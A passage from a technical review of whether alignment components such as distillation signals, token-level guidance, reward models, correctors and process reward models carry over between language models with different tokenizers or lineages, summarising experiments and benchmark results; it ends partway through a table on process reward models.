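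### Does covering more tokens help?

Exact matches are more common than the differences between vocabularies suggest. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied three pairs of models from different families. Depending on the pair, 86% to 97% of the student's tokens covered exactly the same text as one of the teacher's. The share was highest for Granite and Phi, although their vocabularies were the least similar. The two vocabularies shared only 39% of their combined entries, but the student rarely used the unshared ones in the mathematics and code it wrote. A developer therefore learns more from measuring exact matches in sample answers than from comparing vocabulary lists.

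At the positions that matched exactly, the shared vocabulary also held nearly all the probability, averaging at least 98.99% for the student and 99.69% for the teacher. Comparing only the student's 16 most probable shared tokens preserved at least 96% of the gain from comparing all shared tokens.

Hou and colleagues then added the remaining spans to the training, penalising the squared difference between the teacher's and student's total log-probabilities for each span. They tried six weights for this penalty on each of the three pairs, and accuracy fell in all 18 cases, by 0.27 to 1.20 points. It may have fallen because the updates from the spans, as measured during training, agreed weakly with those from exact matches or even opposed them, and grew relatively larger as training went on.

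This is evidence against one kind of span signal, a single total for several tokens. Wang and colleagues' prefix rule supplies a full set of next-token probabilities and covers more than 99% of positions. It beat the strongest of the other methods they tested by 3.7 to 6.6 points, depending on the teacher. But Wang and colleagues did not test training on exact matches alone, which worked best in Hou and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible, and they don't show whether the prefix rule would beat exact matching.

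Wang and colleagues also found that a small amount of unreliable signal can badly harm a model. Python programs use spaces at the start of a line to show which commands belong together. Tokenizers group these spaces differently, so a teacher's probabilities for the next whitespace token partly reflect its tokenizer rather than the correct indentation. With one teacher, training on these positions lowered the share of working programs from 49% to 9%, and 84% of code blocks had indentation errors. Mathematics scores stayed stable in the same training run.

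Leaving out the whitespace positions, about 3.5% of the aligned positions in code, prevented the collapse, while leaving out the same number of other positions chosen at random did not. A sensible starting point is therefore to train on exact matches and add other positions only if they improve results on a separate test.

### Searching over chunks of text

Preference modules can avoid token alignment during generation as well, by letting the target write freely and comparing only the strings it produces. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use this approach with the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version. Their standard setting works as follows:

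1. The software keeps four partial answers.
2. The target writes four possible continuations of each, five tokens long, which gives sixteen candidates.
3. The software turns the candidates into text and encodes them with the small models' tokenizer.
4. The expert and the reference score each complete text so far. The four with the highest log-ratios survive, and the process repeats.

Comparing unfinished candidates this way is reasonable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that an ideally tuned expert's log-ratio for a partial answer reflects the value of continuing from there, but only if the expert writes the rest.

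A chunk can also end in the middle of a word, which causes the "Hello wor" problem again. This should do limited damage because the expert and the reference both score the fragment inaccurately, and the next round re-encodes the whole text.

Zhou and colleagues first used a tuned and an untuned GPT-2, each with 124 million parameters, to steer larger models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, whose vocabularies differ from GPT-2's. The search produced better summaries of forum posts than best-of-16 sampling and, where the vocabularies matched, than token-by-token guidance. Token-by-token guidance with a carefully chosen strength was better at making film reviews sound positive. Swapping "hate" for "love" in a review changes only one token, while a better summary may need a different sentence.

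A later experiment used existing pairs of 7B models, such as Zephyr and its version before preference tuning, to guide models that were already good assistants. An automatic judge compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrected for length. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small tuned models won only about 10% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. The search works through OpenAI's restricted interface because it needs only text from the target model.

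The search can only choose among continuations that the target generates, so it cannot select a token that appears in none of the sixteen candidates. Token-by-token guidance can make a very unlikely token the most likely one, as it did with the answer format in Liu and colleagues' school mathematics tests. The target also generates sixteen chunks for every four that the search keeps, and two small models score all sixteen. For GPT-3.5, Zhou and colleagues raised the chunk length to 100 tokens because the interface had to process the entire text again on every call.

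### Predicting the next byte

Computers store all text as bytes, each of which has 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. If all models could give a probability for the next byte, they would share a vocabulary of 256 entries and the original logit arithmetic would work.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* introduces ByteSampler, which makes this conversion without training. It builds a tree of token sequences that spell the text so far, where only the last token in each sequence may run past the end of the text. The tree includes only sequences the tokenizer would produce, which is quick to check because a byte-pair sequence is valid exactly when every neighbouring pair of tokens in it is valid.

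The third condition keeps the tree small. Earlier parts of the text allow only one valid split, so the sequences start with the same tokens and branch only near the end. For passages of 100 characters, ByteSampler processed an average of 0.72 tokens more than ordinary generation. Including the invalid splits would have required about $2 \times 10^{30}$ tokens.

To predict the next byte, the software groups the branches by the byte that comes next and adds up their probabilities. Suppose that, after "Hello", these are the only branches that cover " wor":

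| Token | Probability after "Hello" | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| " world" | 0.030 | l |
| " worlds" | 0.002 | l |
| " work" | 0.004 | k |
| " word" | 0.003 | d |
| " worry" | 0.001 | r |

The total is 0.040, of which 0.032 belongs to tokens that continue with "l", so the probability of "l" is 80%. The model no longer has to continue from a broken word. The conversion leaves out any probability the model gives to invalid splits, but this is tiny. Ruling out invalid next tokens changed OLMo2-1B's prediction loss by less than 0.03%.

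One experiment used ByteSampler to carry the tuning of OLMo2-1B-Instruct over to the untuned Llama-3.1-8B. At each byte, it added the difference between the tuned and untuned OLMo2 models' scores to Llama's scores.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B alone | OLMo2-1B-Instruct alone | Guided Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems (% correct) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions (% correct) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |
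| AlpacaEval 2, open-ended instructions (length-corrected win rate, %) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |

The GSM8K result is the most impressive, because the combination beats each model alone by more than 20 points. On MMLU, the untuned Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the gain probably comes from learning to give a usable answer. On AlpacaEval 2, the paper describes the guided model as consistently better than the expert, but the two only tie, so the eight-times-larger target added nothing measurable. The experiment lacks a directly tuned Llama, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between untuned and directly tuned Llama the transfer closed.

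Guiding each byte can give slightly different results from guiding each token, even if the models share a tokenizer. The adjustment for a first letter combines the adjustments for all the tokens that start with it. A favoured token can therefore become less likely if most other tokens with that first letter are disfavoured.

The main drawback is speed. Llama-3.1-8B took 13.7 seconds to generate 512 bytes one at a time, compared with 2.85 seconds when it generated tokens, because it had to run once per byte. Guided generation requires running three such models. ByteSampler also supports only some tokenizers, including those of Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 but not those of Gemma 3 or Kimi K2. Other methods can convert Llama 2.

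### Chat templates and special tokens

Tuned models are trained on conversations in a particular format, called a chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends. A module that receives the target's template may process the markers as ordinary text or as an unfamiliar kind of prompt. He et al. therefore rebuild the conversation in the teacher's template and append only the student's answer. The OLMo2 transfer also used separate formats, with the chat template for the tuned expert and a plain question-and-answer layout for the two untuned models.

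Special tokens mark events such as the end of an answer, and many of them stand for no visible text. Two models may use different special tokens for the same event, and comparing bytes cannot match them. ByteSampler pairs the tokens for the start and end of a text automatically, but a developer has to match the others by hand.

Mistakes in matching tokens can prevent a model from finishing its answers. Reasoning models write a marker when they stop thinking and begin the final answer. In some experiments by Wang and colleagues, this marker was a single token for the student but three ordinary tokens for the teacher. No single teacher token spelled the whole marker, so the prefix rule gave it a probability near zero and would have taught the student never to stop thinking. Wang and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the teacher's probabilities for the three tokens.

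To handle the end of an answer, one method adds up the teacher's probabilities for all its stop tokens and assigns the total to the student's own. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the share of competition answers that reached the length limit fell from 97% to 34%, compared with 49–62% for the other methods.

He and colleagues did the opposite and excluded these markers from training. Their teacher, SU-01, can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, so its probabilities discouraged their students from stopping. Excluding the markers slowed the growth in length but didn't end it, so they also needed a KL penalty to keep the student close to its starting point. Whether to transfer the decision to stop therefore depends on whether the teacher's answers are a suitable length for the student. Wang and colleagues saw the same risk with MiniMax-M2.7, which hit the length limit on 55% of its answers to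 one competition. Its students hit it on more than 60%.

### What a shared tokenizer does not guarantee

Models that shared a tokenizer did not gain clearly more in tests by He and colleagues, though they should have if the tokenizer were the main obstacle to transfer. The researchers trained seven students on SU-01, which is based on Qwen3, and tested them on ProofBench, a set of olympiad proof problems that another model grades.

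| Student | Same tokenizer as SU-01? | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 11.4 | 23.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 13.8 | 36.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No | 15.9 | 28.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | No | 26.8 | 42.4 | 15.6 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | No | 21.7 | 44.5 | 22.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | No | 30.8 | 39.7 | 8.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | No | 25.5 | 34.2 | 8.7 |

The two 4B models gained almost the same amount, and Intern-S2-Preview gained as much as the larger Qwen3 model. GLM and Gemma gained less, but they trained on answers of up to 6,000 tokens instead of 32,000. Intern-S2-Preview's gain also fell, to 17.1 points, with the shorter limit. He et al. suggest that Gemma's very different tokenizer made transfer harder, since Gemma's score on a second mathematics test fell from 68.8 to 67.5 while GLM's rose. On ProofBench, though, Gemma and GLM gained nearly the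 same amount.

A shared vocabulary also doesn't guarantee that a module's guidance will be useful. Zephyr and the Llama 2 chat models have the same tokenizer, so Zhou and colleagues could use token-by-token guidance. It brought little or no improvement over the stronger models, while the chunk search did improve them. Chijiwa and colleagues failed to transfer programming skill in Falcon3, and Kim and colleagues' Qwen module produced smaller gains on a larger model, both without any change of tokenizer.

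## Do modules that judge finished answers carry over?

A reward model that scores finished answers avoids most of the problems described so far because it needs only the text. A finished answer is equally good whichever model wrote it, so a perfect reward model would work with any target model.

Developers have long reused reward models within a single model family. When OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022, it used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to tune versions of GPT-3 of every size, up to 175 billion. It chose the small reward model because it took less computation and because training one with 175 billion parameters had sometimes been unstable.

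Real reward models score answers imperfectly, and how much the errors matter depends on how a developer uses the scores. Reward models carry over well when the developer uses them to choose among a target model's samples, but the results are much less predictable when the developer uses the scores to train the target.

### Choosing among samples

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test, with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five sets of prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions and staying on the question. A sixth checks whether equally good answers get similar scores. Twenty language models supplied most of the answers, so a high score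 requires some ability to judge answers from unfamiliar models.

To see whether the benchmark predicts usefulness, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write sixteen answers to each question in seven other tests, including school mathematics, programming and factual recall. The Allen Institute for AI made this model by training Llama-3.1-8B on example conversations, without preference tuning. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of their picks, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's tuned version of the same base model, picked better answers than those built on Tulu models. For best-of-N, a developer can therefore choose a reward model largely by its benchmark score, without matching it to the model that writes the answers.

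However, the correlation describes only one target. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but so many of the sixteen answers were correct that the choice of reward model mattered little.

### Using the same scores for training

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version that the Allen Institute had tuned by direct preference optimisation averaged 60.3.

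Nine of the reward models started from Tulu models, were trained on data that included the prompts used in PPO, and scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark. All nine brought the policy to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three much weaker reward models from the same line, some of them trained on deliberately reversed preferences, left the policy between 38.0 and 56.4. The benchmark could therefore identify bad reward models but not rank the decent ones.

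The remaining five reward models all had high benchmark scores, but none brought the policy above 58.5. The table compares four of them with similar reward models that did better. All the reward models in the table were trained at the same learning rate for one pass through their data. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are collections of preference pairs. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two separately trained reward models.

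| Reward model started from | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Both | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

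The first two rows differ only in the model the reward model started from. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of Tulu lowered the policy's score after PPO by 3 to 4 points, and by 5 to 6 points with both datasets. The reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced between 6% and 43% of the gain that those from Tulu did, although they were better at choosing among samples.

The effect of mismatched training prompts was smaller. PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection, which differed from those used to train the Skywork-only reward model. At matched settings, performance was 1 to 2 points lower with this reward model. This comparison is less controlled than the one between starting models, because the Skywork collection is also much smaller, with 80,000 pairs instead of 270,000. The Skywork reward model was also worse at choosing among samples, so some of the loss may be unrelated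 to the prompts.

Malik and colleagues attribute the larger loss to a difference in lineage, but the two starting models are closely related, since both descend from Llama-3.1-8B and differ only in their later tuning. A reward model from another family might do worse still, but Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer. The checkpoints don't seem to need to match exactly. Two of the nine successful reward models started from a later Tulu checkpoint, after preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and the earlier checkpoint reached 59.8 and 59.9 with them.

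Malik and colleagues advise reusing the recipe behind a good reward model rather than the finished checkpoint. The developer keeps the preference data and training settings but trains a new reward model from the same model line as the policy. The recipe carries over fairly well. Combining two preference datasets gave a better benchmark score than using either alone on every base model where they compared them. But the new reward model also inherits the strengths and weaknesses of its base. With the combined data, the best reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.6 on the mathematics prompts, while the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 57.9.

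### Why the spacing of the scores matters

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show how this can make a reward model useful for one policy and nearly useless for another. Their central quantity is the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that the policy tends to write:

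$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2, \qquad \bar r = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

In the simplest case, where every answer has its own logit and there is no KL penalty, a training step changes the logit of answer $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

An answer becomes more likely if it scores above the policy's average, and its probability changes faster if the policy already writes it often. If the policy's usual answers all score about the same, almost nothing changes.

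Suppose four answers to a prompt rank A, B, C, D from best to worst. Two reward models get this order right but space the scores differently. A weaker policy writes C or D with equal probability, and a stronger one writes A or B.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from reward model 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Score from reward model 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Weaker policy | almost 0% | almost 0% | 50% | 50% |
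| Stronger policy | 50% | 50% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

With reward model 1, the weaker policy's average score is 0.50. C scores 0.40 above the average and D scores 0.40 below it, so the reward variance is 0.16. A step of size 1 raises C's logit by 0.2 and lowers D's by 0.2, so C's probability rises from 50% to 60%. The stronger policy's average score is 0.99, with A 0.01 above it and B 0.01 below it, so the variance is 0.0001. The same step raises A's probability from 50% to only 50.2%.

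Reward model 2 reverses the result, moving the stronger policy quickly towards A and leaving the weaker one almost where it was. Neither reward model is better in general, and both would get a perfect score on a benchmark that checks only the order of answers. They are also equally good for best-of-N sampling, because both rank A above B and C above D. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N.

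A reward model trained on a weak source model's answers may separate bad answers from passable ones very well. If a team then upgrades to a better target model, which rarely writes bad answers, the reward model may give all of the target's answers nearly the same high score.

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for language models in general. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. High variance, however, doesn't guarantee that the policy learns the right thing.

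Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix the example because it has only one prompt. Across many prompts, the gaps between scores may be too wide on some and too narrow on others, and no single constant corrects both.

### Testing the explanation

In their first experiment, Razin and colleagues tested such a case on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, in place of human judgement. They built a perfectly accurate reward model by copying ArmoRM's scores and shrinking them a thousandfold on half the prompts, which kept the ranking of answers to each prompt the same. For comparison, they trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked pairs of the policy's own answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. After they put all the scores on a common scale, the perfectly accurate model still had the lowest variance and raised the true reward much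 more slowly than less accurate ones. With longer training, the less accurate models reached their limit sooner, and the true reward could then fall through overoptimisation.

Of the five ordinary reward models, one was trained only on comparisons of answers from Pythia, the policy, and another only on answers from other models. The second model's scores for Pythia's answers had about half the variance of the first's (0.31 versus 0.63). It was also less accurate on Pythia's answers (59% versus 66%), though more accurate on the other models' answers.

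In a variant of the experiment, Razin and colleagues first tuned a smaller Pythia model on answers from the same collection that supplied the comparisons. The two variances were then almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.75. Making the policy's answers more like the reward model's training data therefore restored the spread of the scores but not the accuracy, which was 57% for the reward model trained on other models' answers and 70% for the one trained on the policy's own.

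In a second experiment, which is closer to ordinary reuse, Razin and colleagues used each of four public reward models, built on Llama or Gemma models, to train six policies. The table gives the rise in ArmoRM's score, in standard deviations of that score before training. "SFT" marks policies that Razin and colleagues had tuned on example answers, and "Instruct" marks Meta's own tuned assistants.

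| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.108 | 0.173 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 | **0.320** |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.243 | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.094 | 0.091 |

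The best reward model differs between policies, as the theory predicts, although some of the differences are within the noise. But all 24 pairings improved the policy, including the eight with Pythia, a family that none of the reward models belongs to. A developer who used GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for every policy would have obtained the best result for four of them and at least 84% of the best gain for the other two. The reward model therefore carries over well, but this depends on the algorithm. When Razin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, the same reward model achieved only 51% of the best gain on Pythia-1B.

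Reward variance doesn't fully explain the results in the table. On Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B were equally accurate on the policy's own answers, at 70%. The Llama-based model had higher variance, 0.53 against 0.41, but produced the smaller gain. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy but was never the best, because it was the least accurate. Variance is useful for spotting reward models that will train a policy very slowly, but not for choosing among those with adequate variance.

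### Errors that matter for only one policy

The kind of error also matters. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) start from the same update rule and examine which wrong scores affect training. The update multiplies an answer's score by the answer's probability, so the score has little influence if the policy almost never writes that answer. A reward model that scores bulleted lists unfairly low is therefore harmless while it trains a source model that never writes them, but becomes harmful when the target model writes them often.

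A correct score can slow learning. Suppose the best answer scores 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, so the average score is −0.44. The mediocre answer's logit then grows about 26 times as fast as the best answer's. Soon the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, so its scores barely vary and it learns slowly. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer would score above average, and the policy would learn to write it without first favouring the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by the correct score can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

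Such a delay can occur without a learned reward model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb, and used a program to check the results. One reward gave half a point for each instruction satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the untrained model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When it initially followed both about equally often, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, but even an exact rule, which has no source model, can suit one policy better than another.

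This makes it hard to predict which reward model will work with a new target. Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen3 families. They compared how well ordinary ranking accuracy and a version adapted to each policy predicted the gains from training. The adapted version ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average, since training would make those answers less likely anyway. A developer can compute it from a modest number of the target's own answers. It usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. By comparison, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 for best-of-N, using a benchmark that didn't take the policy into account.

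### One reward model for several families

The best results for a shared reward model come from Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to compare an answer with a reference answer, in two stages:

1. Many language models of different designs and sizes answer the same prompts. The reward model learns to give a higher score to two answers from the same model than to two answers from different models. This stage needs no human labels.
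2. People rank three answers to each prompt. With the best answer as the reference, the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

Both stages use the Bradley-Terry loss. For a prompt $p$ with answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ from one model and $b$ from another, the loss in the first stage is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, a_1, a_2) - r(p, a_1, b)\big)$$

During reinforcement learning, the trained reward model scores each of the policy's answers by its similarity to a good reference answer that a person or a strong language model wrote in advance.

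Dou and colleagues trained four policies from three families with POLAR and with several conventional reward models. The table gives the change in each policy's average over 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | InternLM3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average before training* | *56.5* | *47.4* | *55.0* | *64.5* |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
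| InternLM2-Reward-20B | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| WorldPM-72B | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| POLAR-1.8B | +6.1 | +5.4 | +5.4 | +4.1 |
| POLAR-7B | +6.7 | +9.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |

The reward model POLAR-7B started from an InternLM2.5 model, but it improved the Llama policy most and improved both Qwen policies nearly as much as the InternLM policy. The larger Qwen policy has more than four times as many parameters as POLAR-7B.

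The reference answers give POLAR information that an ordinary reward model lacks, and a developer has to supply one for every training prompt. The references alone don't explain the gains. When Dou and colleagues tuned three of the policies to imitate the same references directly, the averages changed by −0.1, −0.3 and +1.3 points. On InternLM3-8B-Instruct, a conventional 7B reward model trained on the same human rankings gained 3.2 points. Adding references raised the gain to 4.3, and adding the first training stage raised it to 6.7. This breakdown shows what improved POLAR's results, but they ran it on only one policy, so it can't explain why POLAR carries over to others.

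### Why the results differ

The experiments reach different conclusions partly because they define success differently. Dou and colleagues and Razin and colleagues measured whether a reward model from another model line improves the policy at all, and it nearly always did. Malik and colleagues also measured how much better a reward model from the policy's own line would do, and found a large difference. Their three reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still improved the policy, by 0.4, 1.7 and 2.3 points. The Skywork reward models produced similar gains in Dou and colleagues' experiments, though on different tests.

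POLAR therefore doesn't contradict the finding that shared ancestry helps. Testing that finding would have required Dou and colleagues to train a POLAR reward model from each policy's own checkpoint and see whether it did better. Their results with conventional reward models provide only weak, mixed evidence. Skywork-Reward-8B, which descends from Llama 3.1, helped the Llama policy no more than it helped Qwen2.5-7B, but the two InternLM2 reward models helped the InternLM policy most.

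POLAR may succeed partly because its first stage exposes it to many kinds of answers, from many models. Razin and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar answers can halve the reward variance also suggests that familiarity matters. But unfamiliar answers can't explain all of the loss that Malik and colleagues found. Their reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the Tulu preference data, which included answers from the policy itself, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and it still lowered the policy's score by 3 to 4 points.

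The cause must then lie partly in what the reward model kept from its starting weights. It may be biased in favour of its own base model's answers, as Malik and colleagues found in a separate test. Or its scores may lie closer together, in which case the same KL penalty holds the policy back more. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.0325, but that reduction is too small to make up for scores that were, say, three times closer together.

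### Correctors that rewrite the answer

A module can also improve a finished answer without scoring it. *Aligner* (2024) trains a separate language model to read a question and another model's answer, then write a better version. This corrector learns from pairs of worse and better answers, so it has to learn only the difference between them. Because it reads and writes only text, a developer can attach it to any model, including one available only through a commercial interface. It also avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning, because the weights of the model being corrected never change.

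A 7B corrector, trained once, improved all 11 models it was attached to. Helpfulness rose by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. Models that had already been through safety training, such as Llama2-Chat, became only modestly safer. They gained mainly in helpfulness, especially where the original model tended to avoid risky questions.

The corrector writes the final answer, so its own ability can limit the answer's quality. Larger correctors produced larger gains on reasoning. *Stream Aligner* (2025) reduces this dependence on the corrector's ability by correcting one sentence at a time. The corrector copies a sentence if it is already good and rewrites it if not, and the target model then continues from the corrected text. A small correction early in a solution can lead a stronger target to the right answer, even if the corrector couldn't have finished the solution itself. However,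 the module has to intervene before the answer is complete, so it no longer judges only finished text.

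## Do modules that judge unfinished answers carry over?

How likely an unfinished answer is to turn out well depends on which model completes it, so modules that judge unfinished answers should be harder to move to a new model than modules that judge finished ones. Experiments only partly confirm this. When used with a new model, some process reward models have given worse results than taking the most common answer, but others have kept most of their benefit, even with a model from a different family.

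### How a new model can reverse the ranking

Suppose a mathematics problem can be solved by an algebraic method or a simpler one. Model A completes the algebraic method correctly 80% of the time and model B only 20% of the time. Both complete the simpler method correctly 50% of the time.

| | Algebraic approach | Simpler approach | Success when picking at random | Success when following A's value function |
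|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Model B | 20% | 50% | 35% | 20% |

A value function that is perfectly accurate for A gives the algebraic approach 0.8 and the simpler one 0.5, so it always favours algebra. This raises A's success rate by 15 points but lowers B's by 15, so B would do better without the module.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of such a score into two parts. Let $r(s)$ be the score for an unfinished text $s$, and let $q(s)$ be the probability that a given model completes it correctly. Then

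$$r(s) - q_{\text{target}}(s) = \big[r(s) - q_{\text{source}}(s)\big] + \big[q_{\text{source}}(s) - q_{\text{target}}(s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the scorer's ordinary error, which more data and better training can reduce. The second is the difference between the two models, which remains no matter how well the scorer learns about the source. When B uses A's value function, the first bracket is zero for the algebraic approach and the second is 0.6.

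A weaker target can leave the ranking unchanged. If B completed the algebraic approach 50% of the time and the simpler one 20% of the time, A's scores would be 0.3 too high for both, and the algebraic approach would still rank first. The ranking reverses only if the gap between the models differs enough from one approach to the other.

Scores that are uniformly too high can still do harm when the software relies on them to decide how much computation to use. One rule that Qiao and colleagues test draws just enough samples to reach a required probability of getting at least one correct answer. If that probability is 99% and the score is 0.5, the rule draws seven samples. If the target model's real success rate is 0.2, 21 samples are needed, and seven produce at least one correct answer only 79% of the time.

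The true value of a partial solution also depends less on the target model as the solution nears its end. Once the final answer is written, the target has nothing left to complete, so the true value is the same for every model: 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A value function should therefore be safer for choosing among finished solutions than for choosing each step.

### Completion rates and correct steps

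What the scorer learned to predict determines whether the ranking can flip. Many process reward models learn from completion rates. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote 15 solutions to each problem and then completed each one 16 times from every step. The share of correct completions, called a soft label, estimates that model's value function. A hard label instead marks a step as good if any completion reaches the right answer.

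Zhang and colleagues' own label lies between the two. With $p$ for the share of correct completions, it is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\big(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\big)$$

The formula follows from the same KL-penalised objective as the optimal policy described earlier, with $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. An $\eta$ near zero gives the soft label, and a very large $\eta$ gives the hard label. They used $\eta = 2$ for one source model and $\eta = 10$ for another.

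| Completion rate | Soft label | Label with $\eta = 2$ | Label with $\eta = 10$ | Chance of a positive hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 97% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.98 | over 99.9% |

Labels closer to the hard end depend less on which model completes the solution. In the example with models A and B, the two models' soft labels for the algebraic approach differ by 0.6, but their labels with $\eta = 10$ differ by only 0.14. The algebraic step would nearly always get a hard label of "good" from either model, but the simpler approach would be labeled good too, so the scores would no longer show which approach suits A better.

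A scorer can also learn to predict whether each step is correct, usually from human judgements. Both approaches in the example consist of sound steps, so a perfect scorer of this kind would rate both as correct for either model. It can't reverse the ranking, but it also can't steer B away from the algebra. Such a scorer should be easier to move between models, but it captures less about any particular one.

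Some scorers combine the two kinds of label. Completion labels give credit to a wrong step when the model recovers from it and reaches the right answer. Alibaba used a language model as a judge to remove such steps from the training data for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, its series of process reward models. These models' scores should therefore depend more on correctness and less on the source model's ability to recover.

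### Guiding Llama and Qwen with other models' scorers

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It applies four series of process reward models to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tests the combinations on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

They used the scorers for best-of-N and for two kinds of step-by-step search. Both searches work much like Zhou and colleagues' chunk search but select whole reasoning steps. The comparison method is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the samples and needs no scorer. The table shows how search performed on MATH-500.

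| Scorer | Started from | Model that completed the steps | Search with Llama-3.1-8B | Search with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral-7B | A tuned Mistral-7B | Poor, even below majority voting | Poor |
| RLHFlow, Mistral version | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | A tuned Mistral-7B | Poor, even below majority voting | Poor |
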